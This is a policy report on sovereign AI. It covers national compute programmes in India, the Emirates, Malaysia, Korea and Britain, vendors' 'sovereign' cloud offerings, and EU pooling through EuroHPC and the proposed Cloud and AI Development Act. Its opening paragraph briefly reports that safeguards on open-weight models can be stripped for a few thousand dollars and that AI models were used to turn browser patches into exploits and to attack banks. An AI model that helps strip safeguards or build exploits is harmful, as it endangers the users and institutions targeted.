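The feature that protects the health ministry also protects everyone else with a copy of the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that no developer can enforce its safeguards once the weights are public. The House chairmen said removing these safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

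Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every customer in an evening because it and its cloud partners held all the copies. If Ergo turned out to be just as dangerous, the US government could order Amazon to remove the download page, but it could not recall the copies people have made since 1 December.

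## What have national sovereign-AI programmes bought?

Anyone can download models like Kimi or Ergo, but a government that wants to run one without an American cloud company needs accelerators operated by people accountable to that government. India, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia, South Korea and the United Kingdom all have programmes that promise more control over AI, but they have bought very different things.

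| Country | Public money | Accelerators | Main operators | Chips and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Rs 10,372 crore (a little over $1 billion) over five years | 38,231 on offer by March 2026 | 14 or 15 private companies, mostly Indian | American chips, mainly Nvidia's; Indian models such as Sarvam's |
| United Arab Emirates | No published total | No official count; US permission for up to 35,000 Blackwell-class chips for the state-linked company G42 | OpenAI and Oracle at the largest site; Microsoft and G42 elsewhere | Nvidia chips; OpenAI's models and Abu Dhabi's own Falcon |
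| Malaysia | RM2 billion (about $480 million) in the 2026 budget for a sovereign AI cloud | No official count | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and local firms such as YTL | Mostly Nvidia chips; American, Chinese and local models |
| South Korea | 1.46 trillion won (about $1 billion) for chips in 2025, about 2.1 trillion more in 2026 | About 13,000 from the first purchase | Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao | Nvidia chips; Korean models |
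| United Kingdom | £2 billion for computing to 2030; £500 million for a Sovereign AI Fund, plus £60 million in October 2026 | 5,448 in Bristol and about 1,000 in Cambridge before its expansion | The universities of Bristol and Cambridge | Nvidia, Intel and AMD chips; whatever models users bring |

The third column mixes chips that private companies offer for rent (India), chips bought with public money (Korea and Britain) and chips that a foreign government has agreed to let the country import (the Emirates). India, Korea and Britain together have about 57,000 chips, or roughly 0.3% of the world's AI compute if each chip counts as one H100. That is about 30 times as many as DeepSeek used for its public service in early 2025. These programmes have bought enough compute to run good models for a great many people, but far too little to keep up with the companies that train the leading models.

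### India's spare capacity

India's government pays private companies to rent out chips cheaply. The companies buy the chips and list them on a government portal, and approved users pay about Rs 65 (around 70 US cents) per chip per hour, according to PIB, the government's press office. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports an average winning bid of nearly Rs 115, so the subsidy covers roughly 40% of the price. In March, *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reported that government bodies ran 78 of the 190 approved projects, while start-ups and small firms ran 46.

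By August the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million chip-hours, according to a minister's reply to parliament, summarised in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,231 chips running at once would deliver that in ten days. The total probably leaves out the biggest users, since the start-up Sarvam alone was promised 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours. Adding Sarvam's share would raise the total to about a month of the whole pool's capacity.

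A senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake" in India, and that the government would probably encourage the operators to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world. For the next 10,000 chips, the government plans to buy five years of computing time from the operators in advance. At the average price so far, that would cost around Rs 5,000 crore, nearly half the programme's budget, though users' fees would recover some of that. In February the IT minister had announced 20,000 extra chips, according to NeGD's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026).

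Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects that over 40% of the budget goes on computing, which gets cheaper every year without India's help. Sahdev would rather spend the money on data in Indian languages. The low uptake supports this. The argument is weaker if the computing is meant as a reserve in case foreign suppliers stop selling to India, because falling world prices don't help a country that can't buy. But a reserve for that purpose could be much smaller.

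The programme has had more success with models. The government has chosen 20 proposals for support, and Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The larger one fits on two H100s at one byte per parameter, so India could run a domestic model on a tiny part of its GPU pool even if it lost access to American models.

The chips come from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. Amazon and Google mostly rent out their own chips instead of selling them, so part of this "domestic" capacity may well sit in American clouds. The government has also ordered a machine rated at about 1.1 exaflops for its own data centre in Delhi. If that figure refers to the 16-bit calculations common in training, the machine is equivalent to about 1,100 H100s. Digital India, a government programme, concedes that such chips are "primarily manufactured in one country".

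### The Emirates and Malaysia as hosts

The Emirates have traded money and energy for chips that most countries have to wait for. Their largest project, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building it, OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, and the first 200 megawatts are planned for 2026. The United States approved chips for G42 in November 2025, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The Emirates also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. They have a domestic fallback in the Falcon models, which a government institute in Abu Dhabi trains and whose weights it publishes.

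Malaysia's strategy is to admit cloud companies from any country, and its government spends little compared with what the American and Chinese ones spend there. Meinhardt and colleagues also mention that the Malaysian company DNeX operates a version of Google's cloud that is disconnected from Google's network. Malaysia has much less choice of chips than of clouds. In May 2025, a few days after the US government warned about Huawei's Ascend chips, a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 of them by 2026. The minister's office withdrew the remarks the next day, and the government called the system a private project. Two months later, Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips.

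### Korea's contest and Britain's fund

South Korea is the only one of the five that is seriously attempting every layer. Its government buys Nvidia chips, has three Korean cloud companies run them, and lends many of them to teams in its national model contest. The contest eliminates teams in rounds, and there has already been one dispute over borrowed foreign weights. Part of the motive is political. Yew and colleagues trace some of the demand for Korean models to an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between Korea and Japan, contrary to Seoul's position. Korea also has bargaining power, because Nvidia's accelerators need memory from SK Hynix and Samsung. Korean start-ups design chips for running models, too. In 2025, after months of tests, LG chose a FuriosaAI chip to run its own model, though TSMC manufactures the chip.

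Britain has split its money between machines and companies. In its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), the UK government promises to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030. Most of what exists so far is Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, which also serves companies supported by the Sovereign AI Fund. Each company can get up to a million chip-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Demand looks very different from India's. More than 200 applicants asked for over 67 million hours in about three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would need 17 months to supply that if it did nothing else. But British users get the time free, which increases demand, while Indian start-ups have to pay for it, even if the price is low.

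The fund works like a venture capital firm, with typical investments of £1 million to £10 million. Its first investment went to Callosum, which develops AI infrastructure, and in November 2026 it backed the chip designer Fractile (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). It has also invested in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Google's parent, Alphabet, set up in 2021. A small stake gives the government little say over a company's future, including whether it is sold to a foreign buyer, as the British company DeepMind was to Google in 2014. Ministers can now block a takeover on national security grounds, and that power probably protects British control better than the shares do.

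HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan: "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." The same package includes a biosecurity laboratory that will run partly on up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Here is who holds the four powers in each programme, apart from the country's own government, which can always make laws for its territory and cut off the electricity.

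| Country | Who else sets rules? | Who else can read the data? | Who else can stop the service? | Who can replace the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | US, over chips | The private operators | The operators | Users can change operator, but nearly all chips are American |
| Emirates | US, over chips, security and American operators | OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate | Both companies, or the US through them | G42 could run Falcon on its own chips, at a smaller scale |
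| Malaysia | US and China | Each cloud company, for its own customers | Each cloud company, for its own customers | Customers can move between American and Chinese clouds if they have prepared |
| South Korea | US, over chips | Korean cloud companies | Korean cloud companies | Several Korean operators and models, and some Korean-designed chips |
| United Kingdom | US, over chips | University staff | The universities | Researchers can move to other public machines, all with American chips |

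India, Korea and Britain have made the most progress in limiting a foreign company's power to cut off a service. For example, a foreign company could not cut off access to a machine in Bristol by closing an account. None of the five countries can replace its chip supplier at scale. The Emirates probably have the best access to new chips and the least independence in using them. A government may reasonably accept this if it cares more about having the newest systems than about the risk of losing them.

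### What the vendors sell

Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed the products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI market as sovereign. They used public information, mostly the companies' own announcements, and included a project only if the seller or its partner presented it that way. An Nvidia data centre counted only if one of them called it an "AI factory". By June 2026 they had found AI factories in 25 countries, and 18 partnerships under the OpenAI for Countries programme. They did not inspect sites or contracts, so the survey is a much better guide to what companies promise than to what works. It also leaves out most disconnected systems, because their customers keep them secret.

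Nvidia sells a complete data centre to a local operator, often a telecoms company such as Ecuador's Telconet, and says some designs can be running within 90 days. The country gets locally operated machines, along with software and staff training built around Nvidia's products, so moving to AMD or Intel later would mean rewriting a lot of code. Yew and colleagues add that Nvidia's tools for building models are open-source, but using them in a working service requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. For 10,000 chips, that is $45 million a year at list price.

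Microsoft, Google and Amazon offer three grades of separation. In the lightest grade, the American company still runs everything, but the customer can keep data in one area and hold the encryption keys. In the middle grade, a local company runs the cloud using the American company's technology, as the French firm S3NS does with Google's. The strictest grade is a disconnected installation, such as Azure Local. Amazon's separate European cloud resembles the middle grade, except that Amazon still owns it.

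OpenAI adapts its closed models to a country's language and public services but doesn't offer ownership. About half of its partnerships include Stargate data centres. Countries short of capital may contribute something other than money. Iceland, for example, supplied language data. A partner cannot inspect or change the model, and OpenAI can withdraw, as it did when it shelved its British Stargate project in 2026.

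Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. This is right, but the kinds of dependence differ greatly. Nvidia's customers need a supplier when they want the next generation of chips, while OpenAI's customers need one for every answer the model gives. Meinhardt and colleagues also found that nearly all the smaller companies that sell themselves as local alternatives rely on foreign chips, clouds or models.

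The vendors have a reasonable case. Many local developers had been "at the back of the line" for chips and first got access through these schemes. A hyperscaler can bargain with Nvidia better than a small ministry can. OpenAI argues that most countries cannot build a competitive model, so the realistic goal is access to a well-adapted one. Evidence from open models mostly supports this argument for frontier training. Critics who call these schemes "sovereignty washing" are often objecting to the label, and a hospital that wanted its records kept in the country, under its own encryption keys, may have bought exactly that.

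Stanford HAI, which published the survey, has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers consults for Google. The criticism is more persuasive because it runs against the funders' interests. The advice that governments should accept some dependence on American providers deserves more caution, though the survey also recommends open models, which reduce that dependence.

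### The comparison with oil

In the early twentieth century, governments in the Middle East signed concessions that gave British and American companies exclusive rights to look for oil and sell it. Yew and colleagues, writing in January 2026, compare those companies with today's sellers of sovereign AI. Both have talked of partnership and national progress. Aramco, then American-owned, hired historians to write about its part in building modern Saudi Arabia, and Nvidia's blog describes countries on their way to AI "leadership". In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, later BP, turned political quarrels over royalties into arguments about complicated formulas, which kept its control of the oil out of the negotiations. Yew and colleagues see a parallel in cloud companies' technical "sovereignty controls", which turn the question of who is in charge into one about encryption settings.

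Oil-producing states eventually gained a great deal of money and the right to decide how much to pump. Saudi Arabia won half of Aramco's profits in 1950, bought a quarter of the company in 1973 and owned all of it by 1980. When the big exporters took over pricing in 1973, the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months, and Saudi oil revenue rose about fivefold in a year. Expertise came more slowly, because foreign companies had trained local workers mainly to operate particular machines and kept research and engineering at home. Even a state that gained formal ownership under a new contract might lack the staff to check what the company was doing.

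For that reason, Yew and colleagues want governments to measure how much skill a sovereign AI project leaves behind, and to distinguish training that applies to any supplier's equipment from training that applies only to Nvidia's. This is their most useful suggestion. Saudi Aramco already scores its suppliers on local wages, training and research, and a ministry could put a similar clause in a contract for an AI factory.

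The comparison with oil is a much weaker guide to bargaining. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that oil companies came to buy something the host country had, while AI companies come to sell. A government that nationalised an oilfield held a resource the world needed for decades, but one that seized a data centre would hold machines that lose more than half their relative value in three years, and the replacements would come from the companies it had harmed. Data is the closest equivalent to oil, and Nvidia's chief executive has called it a natural resource that countries should refine at home. But a buyer who has copied a dataset doesn't need to buy it again, and most countries' data has substitutes.

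Iran's experience in the 1950s is a better comparison. When its government nationalised the oil industry in 1951, Britain organised a boycott, tankers stopped coming, and production fell by more than 90%. In 1953, a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister. Iran had the wells, but others controlled the ships and markets it needed to sell its oil. A country that owned its data centres but could not get chips would face a similar but slower decline.

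### Is it wasteful duplication?

Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, thinks most of these programmes are a mistake. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he argues that a company that copies an existing product enters a crowded market where competition wipes out its profits, while one that invents something new has the market to itself. If forty governments each build a national cloud and a national model, he says, the result will be "synchronized mediocrity", with forty versions of last year's technology in markets too small to support one. He thinks countries should pursue "innovation sovereignty", the ability to create what nobody else has, and share the rest with trusted partners. He gives the example of 5G, where the United States had no large maker of mobile network equipment, so its companies bought from allies and concentrated on the software and AI that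 run on top.

Helberg designed Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, and says American firms will keep the "fat margins" at the frontier. Even so, evidence supports the charge that national programmes are wasteful. India has tens of thousands of subsidised chips but too few users. Several Korean teams are training large general models for a home market that could hardly support them all.

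The 5G example is less convincing. In 2022 Congress put $1.5 billion into a fund to develop alternatives to the existing suppliers of wireless equipment. It also offered $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, largely to reproduce at home what Taiwan already did well. American governments evidently think duplication is worth paying for when the United States depends on foreign suppliers.

Helberg also judges the programmes by profit, which is often not their purpose. The essay appeared in June 2026, the month of the Fable 5 cut-off, but does not discuss what a trusted partner should do when it loses access. A fallback can be worth having even if it earns nothing, as a hospital's emergency generator is. It also costs far less than a national champion. The health ministry could run Kimi on three eight-chip servers, with hardware costing very roughly $1 million, while training a leading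 model costs hundreds of millions. The need for continuity therefore justifies buying machines to run models, but does little to justify competing to train them.

A fallback also improves a customer's bargaining position. If changing supplier would cost a ministry $10 million, its present supplier can charge almost $10 million more than a rival over the life of the contract before leaving becomes worthwhile. If a tested alternative cuts the cost of changing to $2 million, the supplier can charge only just under $2 million more, even if the ministry never moves. This bargaining power works only on someone who wants the ministry's money. A government that blocks a model for security reasons, as Lutnick did, loses nothing when a foreign hospital goes elsewhere.

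Helberg is half right about local languages. Markets serve small or poor language communities badly. Yew and colleagues cite pay rates at the data company Scale AI of $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 in Telugu, an Indian language with over 80 million speakers. Public money can pay for recordings, texts and tests that no company would fund. India's shared platform, for example, held 7,541 datasets by February 2026, according to PIB. But a country can use that material to adapt somebody else's open-weight model, as Singapore does. Helberg's advice that each country should own the knowledge it gains from using AI is consistent with this approach.

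Of the replies to his argument, he addresses legal control least. An American court can order an American company to hand over a patient's record stored on its machines, however innovative the patient's country is. A country can avoid this by using a domestic operator, which requires only modest duplication because the operator can still use Nvidia's chips and Moonshot's weights.

### Electricity and water

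Every extra data centre also needs power. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity use, and expected that to more than double by 2030. The public programmes are a small part of this. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws up to about 1.8 kilowatts, so India's whole GPU pool would need about 70 megawatts at full load. By contrast, Stargate UAE's planned gigawatt would use 8.8 terawatt-hours a year at full load, about 5% of the electricity the Emirates now generate.

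A data centre's water use depends mainly on how it is cooled. Closed systems use less water than evaporative ones but usually need more electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, or a little under 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour, and that the power stations supplying them consumed about twelve times as much. At the same direct rate, a one-gigawatt site would use about nine million litres a day. In the Emirates, which desalinate most of their drinking water, desalinating that much would take less than 1% of the site's electricity. The choice between saving water and saving electricity is harder in places that rely on rivers and reservoirs. Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data centre boom, set up a committee in 2024 to vet new projects for water and power use, and turned down nearly 30% of applications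 in the committee's first months.

Keeping AI at home also means running it on domestic electricity. A kilowatt-hour from India's grid, which still runs mostly on coal, causes roughly five times the carbon emissions of one from Britain's. A company can move its computing to Norway or Iceland, where almost all electricity is renewable, but a government that did the same would be putting its machines under another country's law.

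## How far has the European Union pooled control over cloud and AI?

Britain, India and South Korea each buy AI chips on their own. Members of the European Union can also buy together, and many have bought supercomputers that way since 2018. They have pooled some decisions about these machines, which means the others can outvote any one member, and have delegated other decisions to a separate body, usually the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Cloud and AI Development Act, still a proposal in early December 2026, would extend this arrangement to parts of the cloud market.

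### EuroHPC and its AI factories

The joint buyer is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC. EU governments set it up in 2018. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on EU laws, later replaced its rules with *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021). EuroHPC's members are the EU, more than 30 countries (including some outside the EU, such as Norway) and a few industry associations. The Council's amendment, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), sets the EU's contribution at up to €4.12 billion, which the participating states must at least match. If the EU pays in full, EuroHPC has at least €8.2 billion of public money.

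Since 2024 EuroHPC has also been setting up "AI factories", a term Nvidia uses for a different product. Each combines a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help researchers and young companies use it. EuroHPC had chosen 19 of them by October 2025. The largest machine, JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, more than four times as many as Britain's Isambard-AI. Even so, the Council describes the most advanced AI factories as suited mainly to "middle-range AI models".

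The EU next plans to build AI gigafactories, sites large enough to train and run very large models. The Council expects each to need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factories, or roughly 72,000 to 96,000 based on JUPITER's chip count. UKTIN's *European Council adopts position on the updated regulation to create AI gigafactories* describes a plan for up to five sites. Five would have 360,000 to 480,000 chips, or 2% to 3% of the world's present AI compute if each chip counts as one H100. Newer chips would raise that share, but the world total is also growing.

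EuroHPC may negotiate framework contracts for processors on behalf of all the gigafactories. That should get them better terms than the five would get by buying separately, though the seller will most likely still be Nvidia.

### When the others can outvote a state

The EU has half the votes on EuroHPC's governing board, and the Commission casts them as a single block. Members first try to reach consensus. If they can't agree on a decision about a particular supercomputer, the participating states divide the other half of the votes in proportion to what each has contributed to that machine. The decision then needs 75% of all votes.

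Suppose three states contribute €80 million, €70 million and €50 million to a supercomputer. They hold 20%, 17.5% and 12.5% of the votes. If the largest contributor opposes a decision and everyone else supports it, the result is

50 + 17.5 + 12.5 = 80

The decision passes, although the state that voted against it paid more than either of the others. If that state had paid €110 million of the €200 million, it would have had 27.5% of the votes and could have blocked the decision alone, because the others would have had only 72.5%. A state has this veto only if it provides more than half of the national money. The Commission always has a veto, because the states together have only 50% of the votes.

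This pools control, but only narrowly. A state that pays nothing towards a machine has no votes on it, so the others can outvote it only on machines it chose to help buy. The voting calculation applies only to supercomputers, since the Council of the European Union (2025) adjusted the states' voting rights for gigafactories.

### Who gets time on a gigafactory

The EU pays up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and one or more participating states must at least match that. A consortium, which can include private companies, covers the rest and all the running costs. For equipment worth €3 billion, the EU might pay €510 million and the host state the same, leaving €1.98 billion for the consortium.

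Computing time in a gigafactory is divided according to who funds it. If the site had 80,000 chips, the EU and the host state would each get the equivalent of 13,600, and the consortium would have 52,800 for itself and its customers. EuroHPC's board decides who uses the EU's share, which is free for public bodies and for small companies working on their own innovations. A health ministry in an EU country could therefore apply to adapt a model there for free. The EU may also give free time to teams developing open models, chosen through a competition.

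The public funders pay 34% of the cost but have more control than that share would suggest. The company that represents the consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be under European control. Each gigafactory has a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that paid. The consortium needs this body's approval before changing the ultimate owner, moving critical assets out of the EU or signing sensitive access agreements with foreign customers. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund does not get a comparable veto when it buys a small stake in a start-up. The EU governance body has no part in daily operations, however, and a foreign chip supplier may join the consortium if the EU accepts its security guarantees.

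The amendment that created these rules also passed by a pooled decision. It needed a qualified majority in the Council, which is at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a proposal normally takes at least four states with more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47%, but they would still need a fourth state to block a proposal. All delegations supported this amendment on 16 January 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026).

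The European Parliament had much less influence. It backed the plan, with changes, by 604 votes to 37. According to the European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025), Parliament wanted to define a gigafactory as a site with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors, but the Council's final definition contains no number. The Council has to consult Parliament on this type of law but can ignore its opinion. It can't ignore Parliament on the Cloud and AI Development Act.

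### What the proposed act covers

EuroHPC helps with research and training, but most public services run on commercial clouds. When the European Commission proposed the act on 3 June 2026, it noted that EU companies' share of the European cloud market had fallen from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and had not recovered. The market grew strongly, so these companies may well have sold more each year even as their share fell.

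The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Each state where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone", in which authorities decide on permits within 12 months. States would still choose the sites.

The Cloud and AI Development Act would exert control over services mainly through public purchasing. It would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels", and public bodies could normally buy only services that an authority had recognised at the required level. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list the cumulative criteria for these levels.

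| Level | Who checks | Where the service operates | Foreign owner | Foreign software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider itself | Equipment and data in the EU, unless the customer asks otherwise; support staff may be elsewhere | Allowed, with one exception | Allowed |
| 2 | An independent auditor | Equipment, staff and support in the EU | Allowed if safeguards prevent foreign access and disruption | Allowed, with code audits and a migration plan |
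| 3 | An independent auditor | As for level 2, and the staff are EU citizens | Only from countries the Commission has approved | As for level 2 |
| 4 | An independent auditor | As for level 3 | Not allowed | Only if no foreign state or company controls its development |

The exception at level 1 concerns countries whose laws require providers to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021. The act doesn't mention China, but Alibaba would probably fail level 1, while Amazon and Microsoft could pass.

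The test omits two layers of an AI service, the hardware and the model. The annex excludes hardware, so a level 4 cloud can run entirely on Nvidia chips. The act treats remote access to an AI system as a cloud service but leaves out the system itself and its underlying model. A service could therefore meet every criterion and still deliver a model that a foreign government can withdraw.

The Commission deals with chips in a separate proposal, a revised Chips Act in the same package. According to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, the revision would make it easier for the EU to invest directly in cross-border chip projects. That may help in the long run, but a hardware test today would leave public bodies with almost nothing to buy.

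### Who decides whether a cloud qualifies

For level 1, a provider checks itself, publishes a statement that it complies, and submits its evidence to a national authority. Small and medium-sized companies can skip the authority's review. Higher levels take longer. Suppose an American cloud company with its European head office in Ireland wants recognition at level 2.

1. The company hires and pays an auditor, who must be independent and whose fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor examines the service and gives a positive opinion.
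2. The Irish authority has 60 days to assess the evidence, though it can stop the clock to ask for more.
3. If it is satisfied, it sends a draft decision to the other member states, which have another 60 days to respond.
4. The French authority objects that the American parent could still shut the service down. The Irish authority then has 15 days to say whether it stands by its draft.
5. If it does, the French authority can take the matter to the Commission, whose decision binds both.

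If there is no dispute, the two review periods take about four months. Recognition then applies throughout the EU, so French officials would have to treat the service as level 2 even if they thought the auditor had been careless. France would thus be delegating the decision first to another country's authority and then to the Commission.

Leaving the first decision to the provider's home authority risks delay. Under the GDPR, a similar arrangement made Ireland the lead regulator for much of the American technology industry, and other countries complained for years that it was slow to act. The right to object should help, because the French authority, for example, can force the Commission to decide instead of waiting for the Irish authority.

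Recognition isn't permanent. An auditor reviews each service every year, and a provider must report changes that could affect its status, such as a foreign takeover. The Commission can also change the criteria, unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months, a deadline they can extend by three months.

### Which foreign countries could the EU trust?

A company under foreign control could reach level 3 only if the Commission had approved its home country. That country would have to meet six conditions.

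- The EU must have found that it protects personal data adequately.
- It must not be able to use its control of a provider to obtain other data in ways that conflict with EU law.
- It must have no power to make a provider disrupt a service, or apply sanctions that European law doesn't accept.
- It must have no measures that block the supply of up-to-date technology.
- Its cloud market must be open to EU companies.
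- It must give them equivalent access to its public contracts.

The United States meets the first condition at least in part, through the 2023 data privacy framework. It would have great difficulty meeting the next three, given the CLOUD Act's reach over data stored abroad, the sanctions on the International Criminal Court, and the order that withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, nine days after the Commission published its proposal.

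The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, objects in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) that no major technology-producing country could meet the conditions, "including the European Union itself". The objection has some merit, because the EU imposes sanctions and controls exports of sensitive technology, and its e-evidence regulation lets a court in one member state demand data stored anywhere. But the third condition exempts sanctions that are legitimate under European law, so a country that usually follows EU sanctions, as Switzerland does, has a better chance of qualifying than the United States.

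The Commission would have to put each approval to a vote by a committee of national officials. A qualified majority against the approval would block it, but if there was no qualified majority either way, the Commission could usually go ahead. The same procedure would apply to withdrawing approval. A country could lose its approval if its laws changed, and a ministry that relied on a level 3 provider from that country might have to switch providers.

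### Who sets the level for a public service?

Each state would assess its own public services within a year of the act entering into force, and then every two years. It would first identify activities that help preserve "public order", in fields such as defence, policing, energy and health. For each one, it would choose level 2, 3 or 4 after considering how sensitive the data is and how much harm foreign access or an interruption could cause. All other activities would use level 1.

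Each state would send its results to the Commission, which could set a different level under Article 29 if it found the state's choice inappropriate. The Commission would again have to consult the committee, and a government that objected could be sure of blocking the decision only if a qualified majority voted against it.

If a government chose level 2 for its border database but the Commission wanted level 3, the government would have up to 12 months to move the database to another cloud, unless the committee blocked the change. This would transfer substantial power from states, because they would no longer make the final decision on which suppliers can serve their own administrations. The arrangement might also be challenged in court, because the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, yet the act lists it among the fields that states must assess.

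The Commission would probably override states rarely. It expects to need 25 full-time posts for the whole act, only ten of them new, and the staff would have other work besides reading 27 sets of assessments. Public bodies could also depart from the rules if no suitable service existed, if a recent tender had attracted no suitable bids, or if complying would cost a disproportionate amount. European providers have 15% of the market, so these exceptions could cover many contracts at first.

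### Buying together and lending spare machines

The act would let the Commission buy cloud services, software and AI systems for public bodies across the EU. It could sign a framework contract that others use, or buy services wholesale and resell them. At least two states would have to agree before this could start. A steering committee of the Commission and the participating states would approve the strategy for each purchase, and the Commission would decide when to launch a tender and who wins. A city or hospital could join even if its national government did not.

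Joint buying could help small customers most. A single ministry has little to offer a hyperscaler in return for a promise to give long notice before cutting off service, but a group of several hundred public bodies might get that promise. Joining would be voluntary, though, and large countries with their own purchasing agencies may see little reason to take part.

For innovative cloud and AI contracts, buyers would also have to reward bidders who contribute to a European supply chain. The Commission suggests awarding up to 15 of 120 points for this. Those points could easily decide who wins, although the Commission says they shouldn't. For example, a bid with all 15 European points and 86 of the other 105 would beat a bid with no European points and 100 of the others.

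The more modest EuroCloud Federation would let public bodies list spare computing capacity in a shared catalogue, which other public bodies could use for no more than the extra cost of sharing. The lender would have to own the machines, directly or through a company it controls, and private companies could not take part. A Portuguese hospital network that lost its cloud provider might borrow servers from a Finnish agency, but the agency could refuse, and servers bought for tax records may have no accelerators. The federation would be a useful fallback for AI only if some members owned more accelerators than they needed.

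Taken together with EuroHPC, the proposal divides the powers like this.

| Decision | Who makes it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting the act | Parliament and Council | Pooled |
| Running a EuroHPC supercomputer | The states that paid and the Commission | Pooled, with a Commission veto |
| Recognising a cloud service | The provider's home authority, or the Commission in a dispute | Delegated |
| Changing the criteria | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Delegated |
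| Approving a foreign country | The Commission, with a committee of states | Delegated, with a pooled check |
| Setting the level for a public service | Each state, unless the Commission steps in | Kept, subject to a delegated override |
| Choosing among qualifying providers | Each public body | Kept |
| Awarding a joint contract | The Commission, for those who join | Delegated by choice |
| Lending capacity through EuroCloud | The body that owns the machines | Kept |

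### The health ministry at each level

Suppose the health ministry's country were in the EU and the act were in force. The ministry's assistant runs an American model in a local data centre that an American cloud company operates.

At level 1, very little would change. The company's European subsidiary could assess itself, and the data centre already meets the location requirement. The subsidiary would have to disclose its subcontractors and keep technical records about the service in the EU. The American government could still order the parent company to hand over a patient's record or close the account.

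Level 2 would require the company to prove to an auditor that neither could happen. The ministry would probably have to hold the encryption keys and use confidential computing, which hides data from the machine's operator while a model processes it. The European subsidiary would need to be able to run the cloud without its parent. Foreign suppliers' software would need a documented migration plan.

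At level 3 the ministry would have to stop using the American company, unless the Commission had approved the United States. The ministry could move to a firm like S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology under the control of the French defence company Thales. S3NS has no American parent company that an American court could give orders to, but Google could stop supplying updates.

Level 4 also deals with that, because no foreign company could control how the software develops. The ministry would need a European provider running European or open-source software. Even open-source software might not qualify easily, since American companies employ many of the main developers of the programs clouds depend on.

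The accelerators would probably be Nvidia's at every level, and an American developer could withdraw a closed model from a level 4 cloud as easily as from any other. To benefit from the higher levels, the ministry would also have to switch to a model whose weights it could keep. A level 2 cloud running an open-weight model might protect the clinics better than a level 4 cloud running a closed one.

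The ministry's own government would assess which level it needed. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) lists health care among the highly critical sectors in which private organisations could apply similar criteria. A private clinic would be free to ignore the criteria at first, but the Commission could later require such organisations to assess and reduce their risks.

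### Too weak or too strict?

In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future and the law professor Kristina Irion expect the act to preserve the status quo. They estimate that about 70% of public-sector activity would fall under level 1 and never go through the detailed risk assessment. They also fear that the levels would limit how much protection public bodies can require. Level 1 is a minimum according to the Commission's explanation, but the article itself requires these bodies to use level 1 services without saying so, and an official who wanted more protection might therefore face a legal challenge from a losing bidder. Parliament and the Council could fix this with a small change to the wording.

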